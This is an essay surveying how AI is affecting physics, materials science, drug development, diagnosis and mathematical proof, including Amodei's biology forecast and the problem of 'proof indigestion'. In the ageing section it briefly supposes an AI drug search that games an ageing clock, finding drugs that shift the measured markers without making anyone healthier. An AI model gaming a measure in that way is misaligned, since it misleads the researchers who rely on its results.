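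Some calculations can help experiments directly. *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) describes how researchers use algorithms proposed by language models to calculate the amplitudes of particle collisions more efficiently. Other calculations may remain too large for any intelligence to carry out. A complete description of n interacting electron spins takes 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 spins is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and a superintelligence would surely find better ones, but for some materials, making a sample and measuring it may still be quicker.

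### Quantum gravity and the choice between theories

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They have several candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. The obvious way to choose between them would be to collide particles near the Planck energy, where quantum effects on gravity should become strong:

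E_P = √(ħc⁵ ÷ G) ≈ 1.96 × 10⁹ joules ≈ 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light, G the gravitational constant and GeV a billion electronvolts. The energy is about that of a full tank of petrol, but a collider would have to put it all into two particles. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reaches 13.6 trillion electronvolts, or 1.36 × 10⁴ GeV, so the shortfall is

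(1.22 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (1.36 × 10⁴) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴

or about 10¹⁵. A collider's energy grows in proportion to the size of its ring if the magnets stay equally strong. The present ring is 27 kilometres around. One that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,600 light-years around. Looking for small effects at accessible energies hardly helps, because in many theories these shrink as the square of the energy ratio. At the Large Hadron Collider they would be about one part in 10³⁰, whereas the best agreement between theory and experiment that Guevara and colleagues cite is to 14 decimal places.

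A superintelligence might not need the collider, because existing data may distinguish between theories better than people have realised. This has already happened once on a small scale. In some models of quantum gravity, a photon of energy E travels slower than a low-energy one by a fraction E ÷ E_P, where E_P is the Planck energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a 31 GeV photon from a burst about seven billion light-years away. The predicted slowdown is only 2.5 parts in 10¹⁸, but over that distance it adds up to a delay of about a second. The photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began, which counts strongly against those models. The observation is easily consistent with models in which the slowdown depends on the square of E ÷ E_P, because they predict a delay of around 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

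General relativity is the usual example of how much reasoning can achieve with old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and later measurements put the difference at 43 arcseconds per century. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the same figure from his new theory, using no new observations.

Einstein, though, had an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to explain, and he had precise experiments showing that all bodies fall alike. Nobody has identified a comparable anomaly that clearly comes from quantum gravity. Good scientists had also drawn the wrong conclusion from Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier explained it by proposing an unseen planet, but no such planet exists. He had explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus the same way in 1846, and astronomers found Neptune where he said to look. Astronomers could only learn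 which of his two inferences was right by using telescopes.

Probability theory explains what more thought can and can't do here. For two theories A and B,

new odds = old odds × P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)

If two theories predict every existing measurement equally well, the data give no reason to prefer one over the other, however cleverly someone analyses them. A superintelligence could still make progress by proving that one theory contradicts itself, or by deriving predictions that nobody has been able to calculate. For example, string theorists can't yet say which version of their theory, if any, gives the particles we observe.

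凤凰网 imagines AI writing a beautiful theory of quantum gravity that agrees with everything known about the universe. Even that agreement might not be enough to show that the theory is right. By a common rough estimate, string theory has 10⁵⁰⁰ versions. Suppose that particle physics has 25 measured constants, each known to four digits, and that the versions are spread evenly over the possible values. About one version in 10¹⁰⁰ would then match all the constants by luck, so about 10⁴⁰⁰ versions would fit. This calculation is crude, but it shows why a simple theory with no room for adjustment would be far more convincing than one found by searching a huge family for a match.

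AI has made it easier to produce candidate theories and calculations, but not to test them. According to 虎嗅网, submissions to the main preprint archive for high-energy theory grew by about 30 per cent in a year. They had not grown by more than 8 per cent in any of the previous twenty years. AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* lists one example, a quantum gravity paper that the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens of input and output. The paper gives a finite result and reproduces a known correction to black hole entropy. That is a useful check, but any good rival theory should pass it too.

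### From predicted to useful materials

Chemists and materials scientists rarely doubt the underlying theory, since quantum mechanics governs how atoms bond. Their difficulty is turning a predicted substance into one they can make and use. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by its system GNoME, and classed about 380,000 as stable. "Stable" here means only that, by calculation, the crystal would not lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. The calculation doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who examined a sample of the predictions in 2024, found little that was both new and useful.

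Making the crystals is hard partly because it is difficult to identify the product. Also in November 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had attempted 58 predicted compounds in 17 days and made 41. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two metals mix at random. The predicted crystals had the same metals in a regular pattern, and the two arrangements can look much alike in the X-ray measurements the laboratory's software analysed. The Berkeley team replied that its aim had been to show that a robot could carry out such syntheses by itself.

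At the A-Lab's rate of 3.4 targets a day, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 crystals. A hundred laboratories working in parallel would need about three, and a good model could let them skip most of the list. The harder part is confirming the structure of each crystal worth keeping, measuring its relevant properties and learning to produce it cheaply and without too many defects.

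### Self-driving laboratories in 2026

A self-driving laboratory is a closed-loop laboratory of the kind DeBardeleben describes. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička 2026), a survey of AI in science, describes one called ChemAgents, which reads the literature, designs experiments, runs the equipment and revises its plans. It used data from 100 automated experiments to find a catalyst containing five metals. If the share of each metal can vary in steps of 5 per cent, there are 3,876 mixtures that contain all five, so 100 experiments would cover less than 3 per cent of them, and ChemAgents avoided most of the work by choosing well which ones to run. It used Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. A stronger model might have needed fewer experiments, but each synthesis would have taken just as long.

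How many experiments a laboratory can run depends heavily on what it handles. The drug company Recursion performs millions of biological experiments each week, by Jedlička's account, because its samples are tiny, standardised and easy to process in parallel. The A-Lab's powders have to sit in furnaces for hours. Chemists can sometimes avoid waiting by changing the procedure. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University kept chemicals flowing continuously through a reactor and measured them every half second as conditions changed, which gave at least ten times as much data as the usual method of waiting for each reaction to finish. This works for reactions in liquids that take seconds or minutes, but less well for baking a ceramic.

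Much of the delay also comes from outside the experiment. DeBardeleben points out that a sample may need preparation and a facility may need a safety review before an instrument can start. He also warns that a whole programme of plausible experiments can rest on one mistaken assumption, in which case an efficient automated laboratory will use all its resources on work that builds on the mistake. He proposes reserving some instrument time for experiments that could overturn the assumption, and keeping records of failures so that later systems don't repeat them.

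### Superconductors and fusion

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but every well-established one needs either deep cold or enormous pressure. One that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure would make power lines, motors and medical scanners more efficient or cheaper. No known physical law forbids it. Theory can now guide the search for some types. In 2017 physicists predicted that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct not far below room temperature, and within two years experimenters had made it and measured a transition at about −23 °C. The compound has no practical use because it needs 1.7 million times atmospheric pressure.

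Theory has been much less help with the copper oxides, which superconduct at ordinary pressure at up to about −138 °C. Experimenters discovered the first in 1986, and physicists still don't agree on why they work, partly because the electrons interact too strongly for the usual approximations. A superintelligence might find the explanation, and with it a better compound. If the recipe were simple, laboratories could test it quickly. When a Korean team announced a room-temperature superconductor called LK-99 in July 2023, laboratories around the world made samples and largely refuted the claim within a month.

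Turning a working compound into a product takes longer. The best-known copper oxide superconductor, discovered in 1987, is a brittle ceramic, and companies needed about twenty years to learn to deposit it on long metal tapes. Those tapes made much stronger magnets possible. Stronger magnets matter for fusion because the power from a given volume of plasma can rise with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field can give 16 times the power. Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large magnet of this kind in 2021, 34 years after the discovery. The company then had to build a reactor around such magnets, and in 2025 it expected its first plasma in 2027.

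AI could shorten several of these steps by designing the magnets, finding a faster way to coat the tape and controlling the plasma. It would have more trouble with the reactor wall. Fusion of deuterium and tritium releases fast neutrons that knock atoms out of place and make metals brittle, and no existing facility produces enough neutrons of the right energy for a full test. One is under construction in Spain. Suppose that a wall has to last ten years and that a test damages samples twice as fast as the reactor would. The test would take five years, even if AI designed the alloy in an afternoon. Better models of radiation damage could justify a shorter test, but only after long tests had confirmed them.

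Construction can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with ideas. The partners in ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, settled its design in 2001 and began assembly in 2020. Engineers later found cracks in cooling pipes and parts of the vacuum vessel that did not fit together properly. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel to 2039. Robots and AI inspectors might have caught these faults early. They could also build much faster than people once there were enough of them, but no fusion project has such a workforce yet. (Machines that assemble products atom by atom would change the picture more, if they are possible.)

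### Whether AI has changed a paradigm

Jedlička wrote in August 2026 that AI had produced no paradigm-changing discovery comparable to the greatest in the history of science. He argued that it had mostly solved specific problems within frameworks that people had already established. This was still true in physics and chemistry in early December. The nine-loop calculation, the Yang–Mills result and the solved problem about black holes all came after he wrote, but they answer questions posed within existing theories. In October Chandra and colleagues found no notable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics, and in December 虎嗅网 reported that AI had still not led a major discovery in physics.

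Jedlička's explanation is that such discoveries usually depend on deep theoretical understanding and on evidence accumulated over a long time. The failures in FrontierPhysics give some support to the point about understanding, since agents that check their work against their own mistaken assumptions are unlikely to overturn established ones. But the lack of a paradigm change since August is weak evidence about what AI can do, because four months is too short for physicists to recognise one. Einstein waited four years for the eclipse measurements that convinced most of his colleagues. Peter Higgs and others proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. If an AI system had written down the correct theory of quantum gravity in September 2026, nobody would yet have been able to distinguish it from competing theories.

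## Biology and medicine: the forecast of a compressed century

Medical researchers have to wait for instruments, as physicists do, and also for people to fall ill, recover or grow old. Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is nevertheless about biology and medicine. In October 2024 he predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

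### What Amodei expects

Amodei lists likely achievements but warns that he did not use a rigorous method to compile them. The last column below adds a rough estimate of how long a trial would need to run to show that each kind of treatment worked.

| Condition | Amodei's forecast | Time for a trial to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Months in an outbreak, years for slow infections such as tuberculosis |
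| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95 per cent or more | Months to years for treatment, a decade or so for prevention |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may be hard to reverse | Several years or more |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubled to about 150 years | Decades |

He also expects cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because successive rounds of experiments take time.

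He argues, in part, that these results continue existing trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and the 95 per cent fall he forecasts would take nearly 150 years.

### A few discoveries that drive the rest

Amodei thinks that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, which edits chosen genes. He believes that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that nearly everything else in medicine follows from them.

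His evidence comes from the history of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small projects that few colleagues believed in, so money was not the main constraint. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue hundreds at once.

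Some of this evidence has other explanations. A scientist whose early success brings a better laboratory and better students will tend to succeed again. The 25 years before CRISPR editing also included experiments that had to be done in order, since biologists first had to learn that bacteria use CRISPR to fight viruses. If major discoveries account for half of progress, and only they come ten times faster, overall progress is only 5.5 times faster. Amodei's tenfold figure therefore requires the rest of medicine to speed up just as much.

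CRISPR shows how hard that is. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeats in 1987, and in 2012 others showed that it could cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease and a related disorder, in 2023. If AI had cut the first 25 years to a tenth and left the other 11 unchanged, patients would have waited 13.5 years instead of 36, which is 2.7 times faster.

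### Anthropic's search for another CRISPR

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has tried to make such discoveries with AI. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a research group, formed that spring, that uses Claude to explore DNA databases and tests the findings in a laboratory. In the group's first reported search, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

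ART, the discovery Anthropic announced, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of an already known reverse transcriptase (RT), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats that resembles part of CRISPR. When one of these viruses infected bacteria in the laboratory, the cells copied the repeats into short RNA molecules, so the repeats do something, but nobody knows what. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report, in which the researchers concede that they "have not shown that the RT is active". Research on ART is at about the stage CRISPR research had reached in 1987, when the repeats had been described but their function was unknown.

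A team in Copenhagen disputes that Claude was first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, first came across these enzymes in 2022, and says his group had known about the repeats for more than a year. The group had not published its results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that this information had been used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biologists cannot see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

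Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", but did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human guidance and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. According to the report, the search ran without human intervention, but people directed the analysis afterwards.

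If Claude found ART independently, it took less than a day to do something comparable to part of a specialist group's four years of work. That supports Amodei's claim that AI can make discoveries faster. It is weaker evidence that AI finds what people would have missed, since Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many in the field "know about these systems".

### One drug from target to patient

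Most new medicines begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity a drug could change. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and improve that molecule until it is worth testing. After testing the drug's safety in animals, researchers give it to a few dozen people in phase 1 to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands. A regulator then reviews the results.

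The first two rows below use estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The other rows use averages for 2011 to 2020 from the industry group BIO.

| Stage | Years | Share that succeed | Share if failures in people and at review halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate drug | 4.5 | 51% | 51% |
| Animal tests | 1.0 | 69% | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% | 76% |
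| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% | 64% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% | 79% |
| Review | 1.3 | 91% | 95% |
| Whole path | 16.0 | 2.8% | 13% |

If AI reduced the first row to zero and nothing else changed, the path would shorten from 16 years to 11.5, so a successful drug would arrive 1.4 times faster. Even a drug that AI designed on its first day would miss Amodei's ten-year window. The number of new drugs approved each year would not rise unless somebody ran more trials.

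Suppose the candidates are also better, so that the failure rate at each stage from phase 1 onwards is halved. The share of drugs entering phase 1 that reach patients then rises from 7.9 to 37 per cent, and the same number of candidates yields 4.7 times as many medicines, though each one still takes 11.5 years.

Fewer failures shorten the wait when a disease needs several attempts. If a company worked on one drug at a time and started the next only when the last had failed in human trials or at review, it would currently wait about 130 years on average for an approval. This assumes that every candidate passes its animal tests. Instant discovery would cut the wait to 73 years, and halving the failures as well would cut it to 22. Real companies avoid such waits by testing many drugs in parallel, which takes more patients and money.

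The supply of patients for trials could then become the limit. If the three phases of clinical trials need 50, 200 and 1,500 people, the industry now uses about 4,800 participants for each approved drug. Halving the failures would reduce this only to about 2,500, because more candidates would reach the largest trials.

### AI-discovered drugs in patients

Limited evidence suggests that AI-discovered drugs fail less often than others. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that, by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. If these drugs did as well as others in later stages, about 18 per cent would reach patients, more than twice the usual share. But 4 successes in 10 are compatible with a true phase 2 success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, a range that includes the usual 29 per cent.

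The best-known case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), AI discovered both the molecule and its target. Insilico says it went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, a third of the usual time. In a trial of 71 patients, the drug was safe and well tolerated. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo.

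That difference of 118 millilitres comes from groups of about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have produced much of it. A larger trial provides stronger evidence for a Boehringer Ingelheim drug for the same disease. AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025) reports a year-long phase 3 trial in which 1,177 patients took either the drug or a placebo. The drug reduced the loss of lung capacity by 69 millilitres compared with placebo.

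Other results are mixed. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed in phase 2 in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit faded. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which came out of a computational search by Nimbus and Schrödinger, succeeded in phase 3 in late 2025. Computers had found a better molecule for a target that an approved psoriasis drug already used, but most failures in phase 2 come from not understanding the disease well enough.

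Newer models have made the early steps even faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, using up to 12,500 hours of chip time in a 48-hour session. Protein engineers have usually needed months per target. Adaptyv Bio considers Claude at least expert-level at running protein design tools, but writes that AI can't yet "solve all diseases". A binder is a starting point for a drug, so this work belongs in the first row of the table. Anthropic has also begun its own search for drugs against neglected diseases. According to R&D World, Anthropic's head of life sciences did not say what the company would do with promising candidates, which would need clinical trials.

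### Diagnosis with existing treatments

Better diagnosis can help patients without new drugs. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. The agents question the patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis.

The test is a simulation. As *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes, a separate language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals a finding only when somebody asks for it. A doctor or AI system therefore has to decide what to look for, and the benchmark adds up the cost of the tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

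| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for physicians. A cheaper version was right in 81 per cent of the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems.

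The physicians were generalists working alone. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) notes that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than Microsoft's panel. The journal also selects puzzling cases with a definite answer, whereas many real patients have a minor condition or one that nobody ever identifies.

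A study using real patients' cases had similar results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model emergency cases at three stages, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Neither study measured whether patients lived longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients talk to MAI-DxO directly, but has not given a start date.

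### When trials can be short

Amodei accepts that trials take too long, but thinks this is largely because most new drugs barely work. An average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small effect. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients required to roughly a quarter. If half of all patients with some disease die within a year, a trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to detect a drug that lowers this to 40 per cent, but only about 20 in each to detect one that lowers it to 10 per cent.

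Amodei's best example is the covid vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised it in December. Testing and manufacture took up nearly all the time in between. He thinks even that was too slow. If each attempt at a drug takes about a year and most diseases need only a few attempts, ten years is enough for his forecast.

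The pandemic, though, was unusually favourable to rapid vaccine development. Infections were so common that trials produced results within months, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even when a drug has a large benefit, researchers still need to test it on many people to detect rare harms. To be reasonably sure that a side effect occurs in fewer than one person in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people and see no case. They may accept more uncertainty about a drug for a fatal disease than about one that healthy people would take for life.

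### Eroom's law and virtual cells

Sceptics can point to a long record of faster discovery that did not produce more drugs. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes computing getting steadily cheaper. During part of that period the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell and his colleagues blamed, among other things, cautious regulators and the high standard set by existing drugs, neither of which faster discovery removes.

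Ruxandra Teslo, whom Noahpinion quotes on how little AI has changed the world so far, puts more weight on governance and other frictions. The best evidence for her view is that rules differ between countries. Australia lets many early clinical trials start once an ethics committee has approved them, often within weeks, and foreign companies run trials there for that reason. Governments could therefore remove some of the delay without AI.

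Human biology is harder to change. In 2006 six volunteers in London took TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the dose. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Certain human immune cells carry a molecule that the equivalent monkey cells lack. People also differ from one another, so a drug can help most patients and seriously harm a few.

Optimists hope to predict such effects with a "virtual cell", a model that calculates how a cell will respond to a drug or a changed gene. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that AI can learn biology that decades of physical modelling had not captured. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration also agreed that a computer model of type 1 diabetes could replace animal tests of automatic insulin control, but that model covers one well-measured system. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues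 tested how well several leading models predict cells' responses to genetic changes, and found that none beat simple linear formulas. AI has improved a great deal since, but a good model of a cell would still omit the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body.

Scannell's later work gives the optimists their strongest argument. In 2016 he and Jim Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between results in laboratory models and results in people by 0.1 could do more for research productivity than testing ten times, or even 100 times, as many compounds. Genetic evidence already helps predict which drugs will work in people. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The long decline described by Eroom's law also stopped around 2010, and some analysts credit better information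 about targets.

The two sides largely agree that AI that only supplies more drug candidates would change little. If it also predicts what happens in people, it could cut failures by more than half, but researchers will learn how good the predictions are only by running ordinary trials. The first few years of a compressed century would probably look a lot like the present. Infectious diseases and some cancers are most likely to fit Amodei's schedule, because results come quickly.

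### Ageing and surrogate measures

Ageing is the hardest test of the forecast. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and Amodei treats a rise to 150 as another doubling. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. Adding 70 years this way would require cutting the risk roughly 400-fold. A more plausible treatment would slow ageing itself, so that the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every eight.

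Suppose AI invents such a drug on its first day and researchers give it to people aged 60, about 1 per cent of whom die each year. After ten years, about 15 per cent of the untreated group would have died and 12 per cent of the treated group. A trial of 4,000 people could detect that difference, but it would take the whole decade. A five-year trial would need about 40,000 people to detect a difference. Neither trial would show that anyone will live to 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that researchers might double the human lifespan within his period without yet knowing it.

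Researchers would therefore need a surrogate, a measurement that changes soon and predicts the outcome they care about. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood works well because it predicts the course of the disease, and regulators have used it to approve drugs after months instead of years. Other surrogates have failed badly. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 per cent, but in 2006 the company stopped a trial of 15,000 people because those taking the drug were dying at a higher rate than those who weren't.

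The leading candidate measures of ageing are "clocks" that estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. A clock that always gave someone's exact age in years would be useless for testing drugs, because no drug could change the result. Newer clocks instead estimate a person's risk of death or how fast the body is declining, but they don't always agree. In a two-year trial of eating less, involving about 200 healthy adults, one clock indicated that ageing had slowed by 2 to 3 per cent, while others found no significant change.

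Amodei guesses that reliable measures of ageing may be the most important thing missing, and says they must be hard to game. A drug could change the biological markers that an ageing clock measures without making anyone healthier, and an AI system that used the clock to search for drugs would be very good at finding such drugs. To validate a clock, researchers have to show that treatments which improve its reading also lengthen life. AI could help by analysing stored blood from old trials in which researchers already know who died, or by testing clocks in short-lived animals. But no past trial includes people whose ageing slowed by half, so even a clock that passed all these tests might be inaccurate for a drug that did this.

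## Results that arrive faster than people can understand them

A drug can pass every trial without anyone knowing why it works, and a proof can pass every check without anyone having read it. If AI produced such results in large numbers, people might have more and more knowledge and understand less and less of it. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Machines produce correct results faster each year.
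2. People can establish that a result is correct without understanding it.
3. The attention that people can give to understanding results grows slowly.
4. Explanations written by machines do not close the gap.

If all four hold, the share of knowledge that anyone understands will fall. This can happen even if no result is too hard for people to understand. A good student might be able to master any one of them in a month, but there would still be too few students to learn them all.

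Suppose researchers produce 1,000 results this year and understand all of them. If output then doubles every year while the capacity to understand results grows by 4 per cent a year, ten years of work yields about a million results, and people understand about 12,000 of them, or 1.2 per cent. The share falls this far even though people understand about 40 per cent more new results in the tenth year than in the first. How much this matters depends on what the other 99 per cent contains.

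### The supply of results

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are the clearest sign of growing output in mathematics. They came from an unreleased model, but publicly available models were already strong in the spring. A project called First Proof gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten, and that each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

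*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, but points out that even before AI, people produced mathematics faster than they could absorb it. Many good papers have never been cited, and editors often struggle to find a single referee. After an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week.

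The number of papers exaggerates the problem, though. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI split 372 results into 719 files. Many AI results will also be routine, and little is lost if nobody studies them. The share of important results that people understand could fall much less than the share of all results they understand, if they can tell which results are important.

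### Correctness without understanding

Lean makes the second premise true in mathematics. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof a day after its release and left the explanation of its ideas for later. Researchers have also begun to use Lean to record when they proved a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes how mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes used it to claim theorems before writing them up in a way others could follow. Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

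Many AI proofs have not had even this check. Tao reports that websites that collect open problems, such as the one for Erdős's problems, hold dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to judge the proofs themselves.

In other sciences, checking a result may mean repeating an experiment or running a trial, which also slows the supply of verified results. If a drug spends eleven years in testing and review, researchers have eleven years to work out how it acts. The argument that results will arrive faster than people can understand them is therefore strongest in mathematics and software, where checking takes almost no time, and weaker in medicine for as long as trials stay slow.

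### How long 17 million lines take to read

A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 working days, or more than two years, to get through Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean, and might not understand any of it.

Alpöge wrote that he would bet most of that length was unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for the prose draft was a joke, and that the real one was 60,000. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues released a rewritten proof in two editions, according to Rubinstein. At the same pace, the compact edition of 76,000 lines would take under three days and the readable edition of 300,000 lines about ten. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so shortening a proof does not necessarily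 make it clearer.

Understanding a paper takes far longer than reading it. Weinreich notes that explaining one in full to a sceptical audience often takes a graduate course. New experts are also slow to train, but existing ones can change how they spend their time. Suppose a mathematician spends five hours a day on her own proofs and one hour on other people's. If AI took over the proving, she could spend all six hours on understanding, six times as much as before. This gain happens only once, and if output doubles every year, it makes up for about two and a half years of growth.

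AI can also help people read. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript, the rival proof, was written without AI. McBurnett reports that within ten days of its release, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole claim rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

### From a first proof to a settled theory

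Tao's essay, published in August 2026 after a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, explains where results get held up. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, repeatedly finds that it leaves out something mathematicians want, and ends up with a pipeline of five stages. The last column of the table below applies these stages to the Riemann proof.

| Stage | What has to happen | Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
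|---|---|---|
| Generation | Somebody finds a proof | Finished |
| Verification | People or programs confirm that it is correct | Finished within a day |
| Exposition | Somebody explains it clearly | Under way, with gaps |
| Digestion and acceptance | Other experts absorb it, referee it and use it | Just beginning |
| Canonical theory | Textbooks teach the right proof, which may not be the first | Not begun |

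Tao considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians have thoroughly reworked a theory, and AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had reworked in this way. Yet most of the prestige goes to whoever proves a result first.

AI has sped up the first two stages most. When one stage runs faster than the next, unfinished work piles up between them. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". If 1,000 proofs arrive each month and referees can handle 100, the queue grows by 900 a month, and a faster prover would only make it grow faster. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects them to work badly when proofs are abundant.

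Tao's remedy is to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, similarly proposes giving a "motivated explanation" academic credit comparable to that for proving an open problem. Tao also suggests that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a program has verified it.

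That rule suits journals better than first releases. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of his proof, so under a strict version of the rule he wouldn't have released it, and Sernau and Rubinstein couldn't have shortened or explained it.

Some understanding may never come about. Hard problems are valuable largely because people invent new methods while trying to solve them. Days before OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes, Tao warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. Once the answer is public, fewer people will struggle with the problem, and the methods they would have invented will not be among the results waiting to be understood.

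### Whether machines can do the explaining

The fourth premise is the least certain, because AI might explain results as fast as it finds them. So far, its explanations have been mixed. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar and formatting, but often give too much space to trivial points and too little to the new idea, or even obscure it.

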